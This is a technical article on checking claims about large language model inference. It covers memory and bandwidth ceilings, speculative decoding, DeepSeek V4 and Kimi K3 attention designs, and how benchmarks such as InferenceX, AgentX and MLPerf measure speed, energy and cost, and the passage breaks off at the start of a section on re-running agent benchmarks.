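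Arithmetic rarely limits generation speed for a single user. GLM-5 needs about 80 billion operations per token, which eight Nvidia B200 chips could in principle do in about two millionths of a second at eight-bit precision. Reading the active parameters from memory takes about 300 times as long.

### Testing a "runs on this machine" claim

To run entirely in a machine's fast memory, a model needs room there for its weights, the KV caches of all current users and some working space. A B200 has about 180 gigabytes of this memory, so a server with eight has about 1.44 terabytes.

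GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, which take up 372 gigabytes at four bits each, 744 at eight and 1,488 at sixteen, not counting scaling factors. The sixteen-bit version is about 50 gigabytes too large for the eight-chip server. This is consistent with the setup guide for SGLang, an open-source program for running models, which lists eight-chip and sixteen-chip B200 configurations for GLM-5, apparently for the eight-bit and sixteen-bit versions.

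Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take 1.49 terabytes if all of them were in MXFP4. GMI Cloud lists 1.56 terabytes, which makes sense because Moonshot keeps the attention layers and some other parts at higher precision. Eight B200s don't have enough memory for either figure. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives a minimum of sixteen and says the model can "barely fit" in one DGX B300, a server whose eight newer chips have a little over 2 terabytes of memory in total. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same size, so the same limits should apply.

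The memory needed on each chip also depends on how the server divides the model. vLLM publishes a command that runs DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight B200s. The experts are in a four-bit format and take about 820 gigabytes with scaling factors, or 103 gigabytes per chip. But the command also puts a full copy of the other weights on every chip, which takes about 25 gigabytes at eight bits. Each chip therefore holds about 128 gigabytes of weights, leaving about 50 gigabytes for caches and working space. The model fits as claimed, but with less room than you would expect from dividing the total file size by eight.

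### How fast GLM-5 could run

GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters, so at four bits it should read about 20 gigabytes per token. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) puts the figure at 21. Eight B200s can read 64 terabytes per second in total, so at 21 gigabytes per token the ceiling is about 3,047 tokens per second. At eight bits the model reads 42 gigabytes per token, and the ceiling falls to about 1,524 tokens per second.

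No one has come close to either figure. The best eight-bit result SemiAnalysis had measured by August 2026 was 494 tokens per second, about a third of the ceiling. TileRT, a program specialised to serve one user as fast as possible, reached that speed on eight B200s with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The best conventional program reached 136 tokens per second at eight bits and 256 at four.

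At 494 tokens per second, each token takes 2.02 milliseconds. Reading the weights accounts for 0.66 milliseconds of that, if the chips read at full speed. The remaining 1.37 milliseconds come to about 17 microseconds for each of the 80 layers. SemiAnalysis attributes the gap mainly to delays that more bandwidth does not shorten:

- A conventional serving program runs thousands of small programs, called kernels, one after another, and starting and stopping each one takes time.
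- The chips have to wait for each other at many points, because each one holds only part of every layer.
- Each kernel writes its half-finished results to memory, and the next one reads them back.
- Any request to memory takes a certain time to begin returning data. Bandwidth has grown two- to threefold with each generation of chips, but this delay has not improved.

TileRT reduces this overhead by compiling the whole decode phase into one kernel that stays on the chip, so that reading, arithmetic and communication overlap. But each server then handles only one request at a time, and developers have to redo much of the work for every new model design.

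Small overheads add up in other models too. vLLM's engineers cut one preparation step for Kimi K3 from 870 microseconds to 34, which improved the model's overall response time by 6% without changing how many weights it reads.

TileRT also slowed with longer inputs, dropping 31% to 340 tokens per second with 8,000 tokens of input. Reading GLM-5's entire compressed cache at that length would add less than 0.8 gigabytes, or about 2%, to the 42 gigabytes of weights, so bandwidth can't explain the drop. The extra work of selecting which tokens to attend to is a more likely cause.

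A four-bit label can also make the ceiling look higher than it is. FriendliAI's page for a four-bit version of GLM-5.2, a later model of the same size, shows that only the experts the router selects from are stored at four bits. The attention layers, the permanent experts and several other parts remain at sixteen bits. If the router picks eight of 256 experts, as is usual in this design, about 23 billion of the 40 billion active parameters are in those eight experts and 17 billion are elsewhere. This version then reads about 46 gigabytes per token, more than the ordinary eight-bit version. It still saves a lot of memory, because the experts make up nearly all of the file, but it doesn't raise the single-user ceiling.

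### How speculative decoding changes the ceiling

The formula assumes that the chips read the weights once for every token, but with speculative decoding, they can produce several tokens per read. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, the same way it reads input during prefill. The main model keeps the proposals before the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. With the standard checking rules, this doesn't change the output quality. Many recent models, including GLM-5, have a built-in draft module, which developers call multi-token prediction (MTP).

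The gain depends on how many tokens the model accepts at each check. Zhipu reports an average of 2.76 tokens per pass for GLM-5 and 2.55 for DeepSeek V3.2, using four drafting steps on a private set of prompts. Multiplying the eight-bit ceiling by 2.76 gives about 4,200 tokens per second.

That figure is too high for a mixture-of-experts model. The main model has to check five positions at once, and each may need different experts. If the expert selections were independent, a pass would use about 38 of GLM-5's 256 experts per layer instead of eight, and read about 130 gigabytes. The ceiling would then be about 1,360 tokens per second, slightly lower than without speculative decoding. Neighbouring tokens probably share some experts, so the true ceiling should be between 1,360 and 4,200.

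In practice, speculative decoding helps a great deal, largely because today's systems run well below the bandwidth limit. Each pass has fixed delays, and spreading them over three tokens instead of one saves time even if the pass reads more weights. vLLM measured Kimi K3 on sixteen GB300 chips at 118 tokens per second without speculative decoding and 370 with it. The model accepted an average of 4.73 tokens per step on code but only 2.61 on creative writing, where the next word is harder to guess. A speed claim that relies on speculative decoding should therefore name the kind of text as well as the chips.

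This also makes the TileRT result harder to interpret, because SemiAnalysis doesn't specify whether the run that reached 494 tokens per second used speculative decoding. The launch command that vLLM (2026) published for TileRT and GLM-5.1 turns it on, and TileRT first announced speeds of up to 500 tokens per second for GLM-5 on its news page a few weeks after adding the feature. If the run used speculative decoding and each pass produced 2.76 accepted tokens, TileRT made only about 179 passes per second. It would then have used between 12% and 36% of the available bandwidth, depending on how many experts the draft tokens shared. A tester who wants to compare a result with the simple ceiling should turn speculative decoding off.

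Conventional programs are catching up. LMSYS's *Serving GLM5.2 NVFP4 Agentic Workload with SGLang* (2026) reports that a four-bit version of GLM-5.2, using speculative decoding on eight B300s, generates more than 500 tokens per second for a single user. That beats the fastest conventional result in SemiAnalysis's comparison, though the model version and the chips differ.

### DeepSeek V4's claim about long texts

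DeepSeek claims that with one million tokens of context, V4 Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the KV cache that V3.2 needs. For the smaller V4 Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%. The published dimensions are detailed enough to check both claims.

At each step, V3.2's main attention already reads only the 2,048 earlier tokens that a small component called an indexer scores as most relevant. But the indexer still has to score every earlier token in every layer. At one million tokens, that takes about 1.05 trillion operations per output token, or 90% of V3.2's total.

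In 30 of its 61 layers, V4 Pro compresses every four tokens into one entry, and an indexer scores the entries and picks the best 1,024. In the other 31 layers, it compresses every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all of them, so these layers need no indexer. Every layer also reads the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. Compared with scoring every token in every layer, the indexers score a quarter as many entries in about half as many layers, which cuts their work by a factor of about eight.

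The table applies the formula for operations per token to both models. It counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

| Tokens of context | V3.2, billions of operations per output token | V4 Pro, billions of operations per output token | V4 Pro as a share of V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 92 | 102 | 111% |
| 8,192 | 117 | 110 | 94% |
| 32,768 | 142 | 114 | 81% |
| 131,072 | 240 | 133 | 55% |
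| 1,048,576 | 1,157 | 304 | 26% |

The result at one million tokens is very close to DeepSeek's 27%. The same count gives 12% for V4 Flash, a little above DeepSeek's 10%. DeepSeek measures "equivalent FP8 FLOPs", converting operations at other precisions into eight-bit ones. If a four-bit operation counts as half and a sixteen-bit one as two, the shares become 26.5% for V4 Pro and 9.9% for V4 Flash, so the claim about arithmetic is correct.

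The headline figure also describes an extreme case. V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters and V3.2 has 37 billion, so V4 Pro does about a third more work per token on very short texts. The two are equal at around 1,600 tokens, and V4 Pro does less work beyond that. SemiAnalysis' benchmark built from real coding-agent sessions has a median input of 140,000 tokens. At that length V4 Pro needs a little over half of V3.2's operations, a substantial saving but much smaller than the headline figure. V4 Flash has only 13 billion active parameters and does less work than V3.2 at any length.

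For a single user with a short prompt, memory reads limit V4 Pro's speed, so fewer operations would not make it faster. With its routed experts at four bits and everything else at eight, V4 Pro reads about 37 gigabytes per token, the same as V3.2 at eight bits.

The cache claim is easier to check. In V3.2, each layer stores 576 numbers per token for attention and 128 for the indexer. At sixteen bits per number, the 61 layers use 86 kilobytes per token. In V4 Pro, an entry has 512 numbers, plus 128 for the indexer in the layers that have one, but each entry covers four or 128 tokens, so the average is under 10 kilobytes per token. At one million tokens, vLLM's engineers calculate a cache of 83.9 gibibytes for V3.2 and 9.62 for V4 Pro, or 11.5% as much. (A gibibyte is about 7% larger than a gigabyte.) DeepSeek stores most of the V4 Pro cache at eight bits and the indexer's part at four. With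 those formats, and a mostly eight-bit cache for V3.2, V4 Pro's cache is about 10.5% the size of V3.2's, close to what DeepSeek states.

The saving in cache memory shrinks less on short texts than the saving in arithmetic does. At sixteen bits, the 128 uncompressed tokens take up about 8 megabytes per user, whatever the text's length. With 8,192 tokens, V4 Pro's cache is still about 13% of the size of V3.2's.

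V4 Pro can need more memory overall than V3.2 despite its smaller cache, because its weights take more than 800 gigabytes, compared with about 670 for V3.2 at eight bits. A host serving one user at a time would need more memory for V4 Pro even with a context of a million tokens. It would save memory only when serving several users with contexts that long at once.

### Kimi K3's linear attention

Moonshot's Kimi K3 instead replaces ordinary attention in 69 of its 93 layers with a form of linear attention called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). Linear attention keeps one table of numbers, called the state, and updates it with every token instead of storing a separate entry for each. The state stays the same size however long the text is.

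In the simplest version, the model turns each token into a key k and a value v and adds their product to the state S:

S_new = S_old + v kᵀ

Multiplying the state by a key later retrieves roughly the value stored with it. The weakness is that the model never removes anything. If a text mentions that someone lives in Beijing and later that this person has moved to Shanghai, the state contains both cities under much the same key and returns a blend of the two. The "delta" version looks up what the state already holds for the key and writes only the difference:

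S_new = S_old + β (v − S_old k) kᵀ

The model computes β, a number between 0 and 1, for each token. A β of 1 fully replaces the old value with the new one, and a β of 0 changes nothing. KDA also makes older contents fade, at a rate the model computes separately for each dimension of the key.

A fixed-size table can't keep every detail of a million tokens, so K3 retains ordinary attention, with a compressed cache, in the other 24 layers. According to SGLang, those layers use 27 kilobytes of memory per token on each chip, and the KDA state adds a fixed 54 megabytes per request when eight chips share the model. The second figure matches the configuration. The 69 KDA layers have 96 states each, and each state is a table of 128 by 128 four-byte numbers, which gives 434 megabytes in total, or 54 per chip. For a million tokens, K3 therefore needs about 27 gigabytes per chip for the cache and state,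 compared with 105 if all 93 layers used ordinary attention.

Those 27 gigabytes still slow the model down. On eight chips that each read 8 terabytes per second, reading the weights alone limits K3 to about 1,160 tokens per second. With a full million-token context, each chip also has to read its 27 gigabytes of cache for every token, which lowers the limit to about 235 unless the server splits the cache between the chips. K3's speed on short prompts is therefore weak evidence of its speed on very long ones.

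### Why the memory is not constant in practice

KDA layers have a fixed-size state, so when the model reads a single text once, they use the same amount of memory whether the text is long or short. This may not hold for an agent, which sends its whole history back to the model at each step, because servers reuse their record of earlier prompts.

With ordinary attention, the cache has a separate entry for each token, so the server can reuse all the entries up to the point where two prompts diverge. KDA instead keeps a state that each new token overwrites, and to reuse it the server needs the state exactly as it was at the end of the shared text (vLLM, 2026). The server therefore has to save copies of the state as it processes the prompt. Saving a copy after every token would take 54 terabytes per chip for a million-token prompt, far more than ordinary attention needs.

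vLLM saves copies selectively. It can keep one at regular intervals, for example every 32,000 tokens, and it always keeps one at the end of each prompt, because an agent's next request usually begins with the previous one. It can also save a copy when it sees the same opening text for the second time, which catches instructions that many users share. If the nearest copy is too early, the server has to process the tokens in between again.

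Copies at regular intervals take little memory. In a million-token session, saving one every 32,000 tokens adds about 1.7 gigabytes per chip to the 27 gigabytes of ordinary cache. Copies at the ends of prompts can take much more, because each one uses as much space as the ordinary cache for about 2,000 tokens, however short the new prompt was. If the server kept every copy, an agent that takes 500 steps would fill 27 gigabytes per chip with them, which would double the memory for a million-token session. Servers can delete old copies or move them to slower memory, but then they may have to repeat some prefill.

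*Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari et al., 2026), SemiAnalysis' study of the model, also concludes that linear attention does not use a constant amount of memory in real service. A test of K3's memory needs should therefore use many requests that build on one another, as an agent's do, with prompt reuse turned on. Testing with a single long prompt would understate how much memory the model needs.

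### KV throughput

Chen and colleagues also argue that cache size alone is a poor measure of efficiency. The same cache can be a serious burden on a server whose memory is nearly full of weights and a minor one on a server with plenty of room. Cache size also leaves out how long the model takes to process the input. They prefer KV throughput, which Moonshot and Tsinghua University define in *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026):

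**KV throughput = size of the KV cache / time to prefill the input**

KV throughput is measured in gigabits per second and depends on input length. A model that takes two seconds to produce a 10-gigabyte KV cache has a KV throughput of 40 gigabits per second.

Large hosts often run prefill and decode on separate machines and send the KV cache from one to the other. If the network is slower than the KV throughput, caches pile up and the prefill machines have to wait. KV throughput also indicates how fast a server must be able to move caches to slower memory or disk.

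*Prefill-as-a-Service* measured how fast six models produced key-value cache data on eight Nvidia H200 chips. With inputs of 32,000 tokens, MiniMax-M2.5, which uses ordinary attention in every layer, produced 59.9 gigabits per second. MiMo-V2-Flash, most of whose layers attend only to recent tokens, produced 4.7. Ring-2.5-1T, which combines linear attention with a compressed cache much as K3 does, produced 2.6 despite having a trillion parameters. A cluster of 512 chips would need a connection of 3.8 terabits per second for MiniMax-M2.5 and about 170 gigabits per second for Ring-2.5-1T. An ordinary link between data centres can carry the latter.

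KV throughput is a good measure of how much network a model needs, but it can mislead as a general measure of efficiency. A lower figure can reflect a smaller cache, which is an improvement, or just slower prefill. Between inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, MiniMax-M2.5's KV throughput fell from 59.9 to 47.8 gigabits per second. Its cache was four times as large at the longer length, so prefill must have taken about five times as long. A model that speeds up its prefill without shrinking its cache gets a higher, and therefore worse, score. Testers should report the cache size and prefill time along with KV throughput. They can calculate the cache size from the configuration file, but measuring prefill time requires running the model.

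## Measuring speed, energy and cost on real hardware

The configuration file shows how fast a model could run on a given machine, but measuring its actual speed and cost requires running it on real hardware. A single tokens-per-second figure isn't enough to determine either, because the same chip can run the same model quickly for a few users or slowly for many.

When a chip serves many users at once, it can read a weight from memory once and use it for several of them. This raises total output, but each step takes longer, so every user waits longer for each token. Testers therefore report both throughput per chip and interactivity, the tokens per second that one user receives. SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, InferenceX, measures both. In one configuration, raising interactivity from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut throughput per chip from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

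Cost follows from throughput:

**Cost per million tokens = hourly chip price / tokens per chip per hour × 1,000,000**

Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour. At 5,900 tokens per second, it processes 21.2 million tokens an hour, at $0.14 per million. At 200 tokens per second, it processes 720,000 tokens an hour, at $4.17 per million. A vendor could truthfully advertise both 260 tokens per second and $0.14 per million tokens for this system, although no customer could get both at the same time.

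The formula assumes that the chip is busy for the whole hour. If it sits idle half the time, each token costs twice as much.

The result also depends on which tokens are counted. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* reports a test where an AMD server with eight chips gave 256 users 9.4 tokens per second each. That is about 300 output tokens per second per chip, but the reported throughput is 2,256. Each request had 8,192 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens, so the reported figure must include input tokens. If the figures of 5,900 and 200 in the first example include input tokens in the same proportion, the cost per million output tokens is nine times as high, at $1.27 and $37.50 respectively.

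The best hardware can also change along the curve. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) ran DeepSeek R1, an older model, on B200 servers, which link eight Nvidia chips, and on GB200 NVL72 racks, which link 72 chips of the same generation. At 60 tokens per second per user, each chip in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a chip in the server. At 130 tokens per second per user, that advantage had nearly disappeared, and the rack cost more per token.

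### How InferenceX works

InferenceX runs open-weight models on more than 1,000 chips, mostly from Nvidia and AMD. Its fixed-length tests use three kinds of request: about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output (1K/1K), 8K/1K and 1K/8K. For each combination of model, chip and serving program, it raises the number of simultaneous requests step by step and records both speeds. It plots the settings that no other setting beats on both speeds.

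Companies often run benchmarks with software built just for the test, which customers never use, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*. InferenceX therefore relies mainly on public versions and published settings of programs such as vLLM and SGLang, and repeats the tests as the software changes. It publishes its code, logs and an accuracy check for each data point.

Since August 2026, the charts have combined runs with and without speculative decoding into one curve for each chip and program. Neighbouring points may therefore come from quite different setups, and readers have to open each point to see its settings.

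InferenceX calculates costs from SemiAnalysis' estimates of what a large cloud company pays to own and run each chip. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* assumes $2.31 an hour for a GB300, a newer Nvidia chip, and $1.50 for AMD's MI355X. Customers who rent chips usually pay more, because the host adds a margin. To estimate their own costs, they need to put their hourly price into the formula, which could change the ranking if the margin differs between chips.

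### DeepSeek V4 Pro on different chips

SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares chips at 200 tokens per second per user, which is fast for a model of this size. These are the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro with 8K/1K requests and four-bit weights:

| Chip | Serving program | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300, eight-chip server | SGLang | $1.41 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72, 72-chip rack | Dynamo with SGLang | $2.10 |
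| Nvidia B200, eight-chip server | vLLM | about $2.15 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72, 72-chip rack | Dynamo with SGLang | $5.92 |
| AMD MI355X, eight-chip server | – | Could not reach this speed |

The B200 figure comes from the percentages on the page, which compare the other chips with the B200. Dynamo is Nvidia's software for coordinating many servers.

GB300 does much better at lower speeds. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) found in June that GB300 beat every other system at every speed they analysed. They put its cost at $0.156 per million output tokens at 50 tokens per second per user.

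That price probably either counts input tokens as well as output tokens, or leaves out the chips that handle prefill. At $2.31 an hour, it implies about 4,100 tokens per second per chip. If those were all output tokens, the system would also have to process about 33,000 input tokens per second for every chip counted. When a system runs prefill and decode on separate chips, Patel and colleagues divide output by the number of decode chips alone, although a buyer has to pay for both.

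### Day 0 to Day 43

DeepSeek released V4 Pro's weights on 24 April 2026. That day, SemiAnalysis tried to run the model on every chip it had, using the public software available, and it repeated the tests until 6 June. The results show how much measured speed can change while the model stays the same.

On Nvidia chips, vLLM and SGLang ran the model on the first day with few problems. A GB200 rack with separate prefill chips was already up to five times as productive as a B200 server at low interactivity. On Day 3, SGLang added support for speculative decoding, which substantially raised throughput at high interactivity.

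At first, AMD's MI355X could run only an eight-bit version because the software for DeepSeek's four-bit format did not work. Each user received one or two tokens per second, slower than most people read. AMD's serving program, ATOM, could handle only one user at a time.

Nvidia's own program, TensorRT-LLM, had a more dangerous fault. Part of it could handle only models with an internal width of 4,096 numbers, and V4 Pro's is 7,168. The program originally stopped with an error message, but Nvidia engineers removed the check instead of adding support for the larger width. For more than a week, the program ran V4 Pro at its default settings without crashing but produced invalid text. SemiAnalysis eventually wrote the fix. Anyone who measured only speed during that time could have published a result for a model that was not working.

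The biggest improvement came on the MI355X, where throughput per chip rose 33-fold in 26 days, from a best of 67 tokens per second in the first day's run to 2,256. SemiAnalysis' headline figure is 110-fold, measured from a first-day point of 20.4 tokens per second, with interactivity also rising from 2.4 to 9.4. That comparison overstates the software's effect because the first point is an eight-bit run with eight users and the second is a four-bit run with 256.

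It's fairer to start on 2 May, when the four-bit weights first worked, and compare throughput at the same interactivity:

| Tokens per second per user | Throughput on 2 May | 10 May | 21 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 169 | 1,208 | 2,162 |
| 20 | 61 | 361 | 876 |
| 30 | Not reached | 205 | 653 |
| 50 | Not reached | Not reached | 140 |

Throughput at speeds of 10 to 20 tokens per second rose 11- to 14-fold in 19 days on the same chip, with the same weights and precision. AMD's engineers did this mostly by replacing slow general-purpose code with code written for the chip and merging many small operations into a few larger ones.

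Even then, a B200 server running SGLang was about five times as productive as the MI355X at 15 to 30 tokens per second. On paper, the MI355X has 60% more memory than the B200, the same memory bandwidth and 12% more arithmetic capacity. Its links to neighbouring chips are slower, but SemiAnalysis attributes nearly all of the gap to software. Many buyers would not have matched even the MI355X results, because SemiAnalysis used a separate branch of SGLang that AMD's engineers were working on. It estimated that the main version would perform about ten times worse.

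Nvidia's systems also improved, though they performed better to begin with. Throughput on the B300 tripled in less than a week after SGLang adopted a new program for the expert layers. On the GB300, engineers spread the experts over 16 chips instead of eight and assigned more chips to prefill. At 50 tokens per second per user, the B200's throughput rose about 1.7-fold over the 43 days.

A speed test from a model's first few weeks therefore measures the state of the software as much as the model. Poor results on an MI355X in April would not have been evidence against DeepSeek's efficiency claims. This also affects comparisons between models, because an older design has usually had months of tuning. Patel and colleagues found no change over four months when they ran DeepSeek R1 on Nvidia's older H200 chip with TensorRT-LLM, which was already close to its limit. A tester who compares a new model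 with an established one should repeat the test after a month or two before concluding that the new one is slow.

### Replaying coding-agent sessions

The fixed-length tests don't resemble the work of a coding agent, which resends its growing history at every step. SemiAnalysis built AgentX to reproduce this traffic. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) explain how it works in *AgentX*.

The team recorded the requests that SemiAnalysis employees' coding agents sent to closed models in more than 8,000 sessions, which cost over $3 million. The first version of AgentX uses 393 sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. To keep the contents private, the team cut each request into blocks of 64 tokens and replaced each block with a hash of its text and the blocks before it. Requests that begin with the same text therefore begin with the same hashes, so when the replay fills the blocks with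 artificial code, a server can reuse its cache as it could have with the original text.

The replay also preserves the order and timing of requests. It waits a median of 3.84 seconds while the agent would have been using tools, and sends each request only after the earlier ones it depends on have finished. In 44% of the sessions, the main agent starts subagents, which work on parts of the task at the same time and begin with an empty context.

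In SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, each session starts at a point between 25% and 75% of the way through, and the server has time to fill its cache before an hour of measurement begins. With speculative decoding, a draft model may predict artificial text unusually well or badly, so AgentX fixes the number of accepted tokens at an average from a separate set of coding tasks.

The median input is about 140,000 tokens, while the median output is only 444. With such long inputs, a server's performance depends heavily on how much of its cache it can keep and reuse. In a test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a B300 server with 384 simultaneous sessions found 91% of the input in its fast memory. A B200 server, which has less fast memory, found only 73% there with 196 sessions and fetched nearly another 20% from slower memory. The B300 could reach a higher maximum throughput, but the two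 servers had similar throughput per dollar.

A server can also have enough room for the cache but reuse too little of it. When Quilici and colleagues ran MiniMax M3, another Chinese open-weight model, on GB200 chips, one setup reused 28.8% of the input although 96% was reusable. This happened because each group of chips kept its own cache, and requests often went to a group that didn't have the data they needed. B200 and B300 servers ran this model at a lower cost than the larger GB200 racks.

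For Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the cost ranking of two systems reverses between workloads. At 200 tokens per second per user, a GB300 rack costs more than five times as much per token as a B200 server on 8K/1K requests, but about half as much on AgentX. The workload may not explain all of this difference, because the weight precision also changes. On 8K/1K, the GB300 result uses eight-bit weights and the B200 result uses four-bit weights, while on AgentX the precisions are reversed. SemiAnalysis uses the best available configuration for each chip, which helps buyers choose among current options but makes it hard to tell why one did better.

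Prices from the two tests are not comparable either. SemiAnalysis' cost page for DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX lists $0.02 per million tokens on GB300 and $0.12 on MI355X, at 97 tokens per second per user. The GB300 price is so low because most of the tokens are input that the server has already processed, so it is not the price of a million tokens of new text. The median request in these runs had about 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens.

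Updating or switching the serving program can change which chip does better on AgentX. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that AMD's MI355X running SGLang matched a B200 running vLLM on performance per dollar until 21 August 2026, when updates to vLLM put the B200 ahead. The MI355X did better with ATOM, beating the B200 running vLLM on total response time, but it did not beat the B200 running SGLang. SemiAnalysis also says that few AI labs want to run ATOM in production.

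Time to first token, the wait before a response begins, should have its own column in any report. One change to SGLang raised output throughput on AgentX by 141% by making the server spend more time on decode between batches of new input, but the median time to first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds. That may suit an agent working overnight, but probably not a programmer waiting at a screen.

AgentX measures the server's performance, not whether the agent succeeds, and it can't detect wrong answers because its text has no meaning. SGLang once had a fault that put parts of the cache in the wrong place when prefill and decode ran on separate chips. On a test of finding facts in a 127,500-token text, the model got 2 of 128 right before the repair and all 128 afterwards. A speed test alone would not have revealed the fault, so testers should also run an accuracy test on the same setup.

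The sessions also come from one company and one harness. Claude Code adds a lot of instructions to each request. A simpler harness would have shorter inputs and might favour different hardware. A buyer with unusual work should record and replay some of its own sessions.

### MLPerf Inference

MLPerf Inference is an older benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Companies run the tests on their own systems and submit the results for review. In offline mode, all requests are available at the start and only throughput counts. In server mode, requests arrive at random times and the system has to respond within set time limits.

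StorageReview reports Nvidia's results from version 6.0, released in April 2026. Four GB300 racks with 288 chips processed 2.49 million tokens per second on DeepSeek R1 in offline mode and 1.56 million in server mode, or about 8,700 and 5,400 per chip. The time limits in server mode therefore reduced throughput by 38%.

In version 6.1, from September, AMD took first place on DeepSeek R1 in both modes with a cluster of 512 MI355X chips, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). Nvidia's largest entries had 288 chips. First place alone therefore doesn't show that AMD's chips are faster individually, which would require a total throughput at least 78% higher than Nvidia's. The article also reports that software updates raised Nvidia's results to as much as 1.6 times their level in version 6.0, five months earlier.

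MLPerf is better suited to comparing hardware than to checking a new model. A result for DeepSeek R1, which dates from January 2025, can't confirm a claim about Kimi K3.1 Pro. However, the benchmark has started to include agents. *NVIDIA Jetson Thor speeds edge agentic inference in MLPerf v6.1* (Daws, 2026) describes a multi-turn test for small devices that run models outside data centres. In November, Nvidia published its first results from MLPerf Endpoints, a newer test that also covers agent work.

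### Energy per token and per response

Energy per token is power divided by throughput:

**Joules per token = watts per chip / tokens per second per chip**

Shan and colleagues assume that a data centre has to supply 2.17 kilowatts for each B200, including cooling and other overheads. This is about twice Nvidia's power rating for the chip itself. At 50 tokens per second per user, V4 Pro ran at about 300,000 tokens per second per megawatt on the first day and almost 500,000 by 5 June. Energy per token therefore fell from 3.3 joules to about 2, entirely because of software.

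For a single 8K/1K response, that is a fall from about 8.5 watt-hours to 5.1, if the throughput includes input tokens as it does in the MI355X tests. If it counts only output tokens, the June figure is 0.57 watt-hours. These are estimates based on the power that the data centre sets aside rather than the power the chips actually draw. Quilici and colleagues say that SemiAnalysis has begun to collect power measurements, which should make later figures more reliable.

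Other energy benchmarks measure different parts of the system. ML.ENERGY, which began at the University of Michigan, measures the energy AI chips use while serving many requests. AI Energy Score, which Hugging Face and Salesforce helped to create, reports the chips' energy use per 1,000 queries. Both leave out cooling and the rest of the server. MLPerf's optional power test measures the electricity supplied to the whole system, but also leaves out the building's cooling. The same model on the same chip will look most efficient on a chip-only measure and least efficient on a data-centre measure like SemiAnalysis', so these figures should not appear in one ranking.

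Claims about Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, show how much the choice of workload and baseline can matter:

- Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) report 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of GB200 on DeepSeek R1, from early samples.
- Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports more than 10 times the throughput per watt of the previous generation on agent work in MLPerf Endpoints.
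- NVIDIA reports up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 on AgentX, in preview results that still await SemiAnalysis' review.

All three may be correct. An "up to" figure usually comes from the point on the curve where the older system does worst, often at a speed it can barely reach. A buyer should look for the gain at the speed its users need.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* is a second source of energy measurements for agent work. It also replays real coding sessions, and it plots throughput per megawatt against output speed for models including DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. If it and AgentX agreed on the same model and chip, that would be stronger evidence than either result alone.

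### Who runs the benchmarks

InferenceX relies on the companies whose chips it ranks, although SemiAnalysis describes it as independent and vendor-neutral. Patel and colleagues thank Nvidia for access to its GB300 systems and to servers with every data-centre chip from the previous four years, and dozens of AMD engineers for help with software. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, lent two GB300 racks for the V4 Pro tests. The program that replays AgentX sessions came from Nvidia, although SemiAnalysis keeps its own copy. SemiAnalysis also sells subscriptions and the cost model it uses to calculate prices.

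These ties don't appear to have made the coverage more favourable. The articles criticise both Nvidia and AMD harshly, and outsiders can rerun the tests from the published code. Uneven engineering effort is the more likely source of bias, since a chip does better when its maker sends people to tune it. Quilici and colleagues say the H200 did badly on Kimi K3 partly because nobody had concentrated on tuning it for that model.

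Chip companies have a more direct role in MLPerf, because they help design the tests and also submit results. MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* names task force chairs from Nvidia, Dell and Krai. Nvidia also helped develop MLPerf Endpoints before announcing that it had swept the first results it submitted. Artificial Analysis says its work with hosts and chip companies shaped AA-AgentPerf. Companies with the hardware probably know best how to test it, but they also have an interest in workloads that suit their products. A buyer should give more weight to a result that someone without such an interest has reproduced.

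### What a measurement should disclose

SemiAnalysis publishes nine rules for comparing AgentX results, which include reporting failed and unstable runs. A complete report of a speed, energy or cost test should give:

- the exact model files and the precision of each part, since "FP4" may describe only the experts
- the serving program, its version, any side branch and the date of the test
- the type and number of chips, how they are linked, and how many handle prefill and decode
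- the input and output lengths, or the recorded sessions, with the share of input that came from the cache
- throughput, interactivity and time to first token at several numbers of users, including the slowest 10% of requests
- which tokens the throughput counts and which chips it is divided among
- whether speculative decoding was on, and how many tokens the model accepted per step
- an accuracy score from the same setup
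- the hourly price per chip, whether an owner or a renter pays it, and how busy the chips were
- whether power covers the chip, the server or the data centre, and whether it is a measurement or a rating
- any runs that failed, and who supplied the hardware and engineering help

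## Re-running agent benchmarks

Speed and cost tests don't show whether an agent finishes its work, which is what agent benchmarks measure. The model works on a task in a prepared environment, such as a folder of code on a virtual machine, until it stops or reaches a limit. A program called a grader, or verifier, then checks the result. To re-run one of these benchmarks, a tester should:

1. choose the benchmark and record its exact version
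2. fix the harness, tools, token budget, time limit, hardware limits and reasoning effort before the first attempt
3. attempt every task several times
4. read transcripts of both successes and failures
5. report the score with its uncertainty and all the settings

Much of the evidence on how these choices affect scores comes from Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark led by Stanford University and the Laude Institute. The agent uses a command line to complete tasks such as debugging code, configuring systems and training small models.

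### Choosing the version

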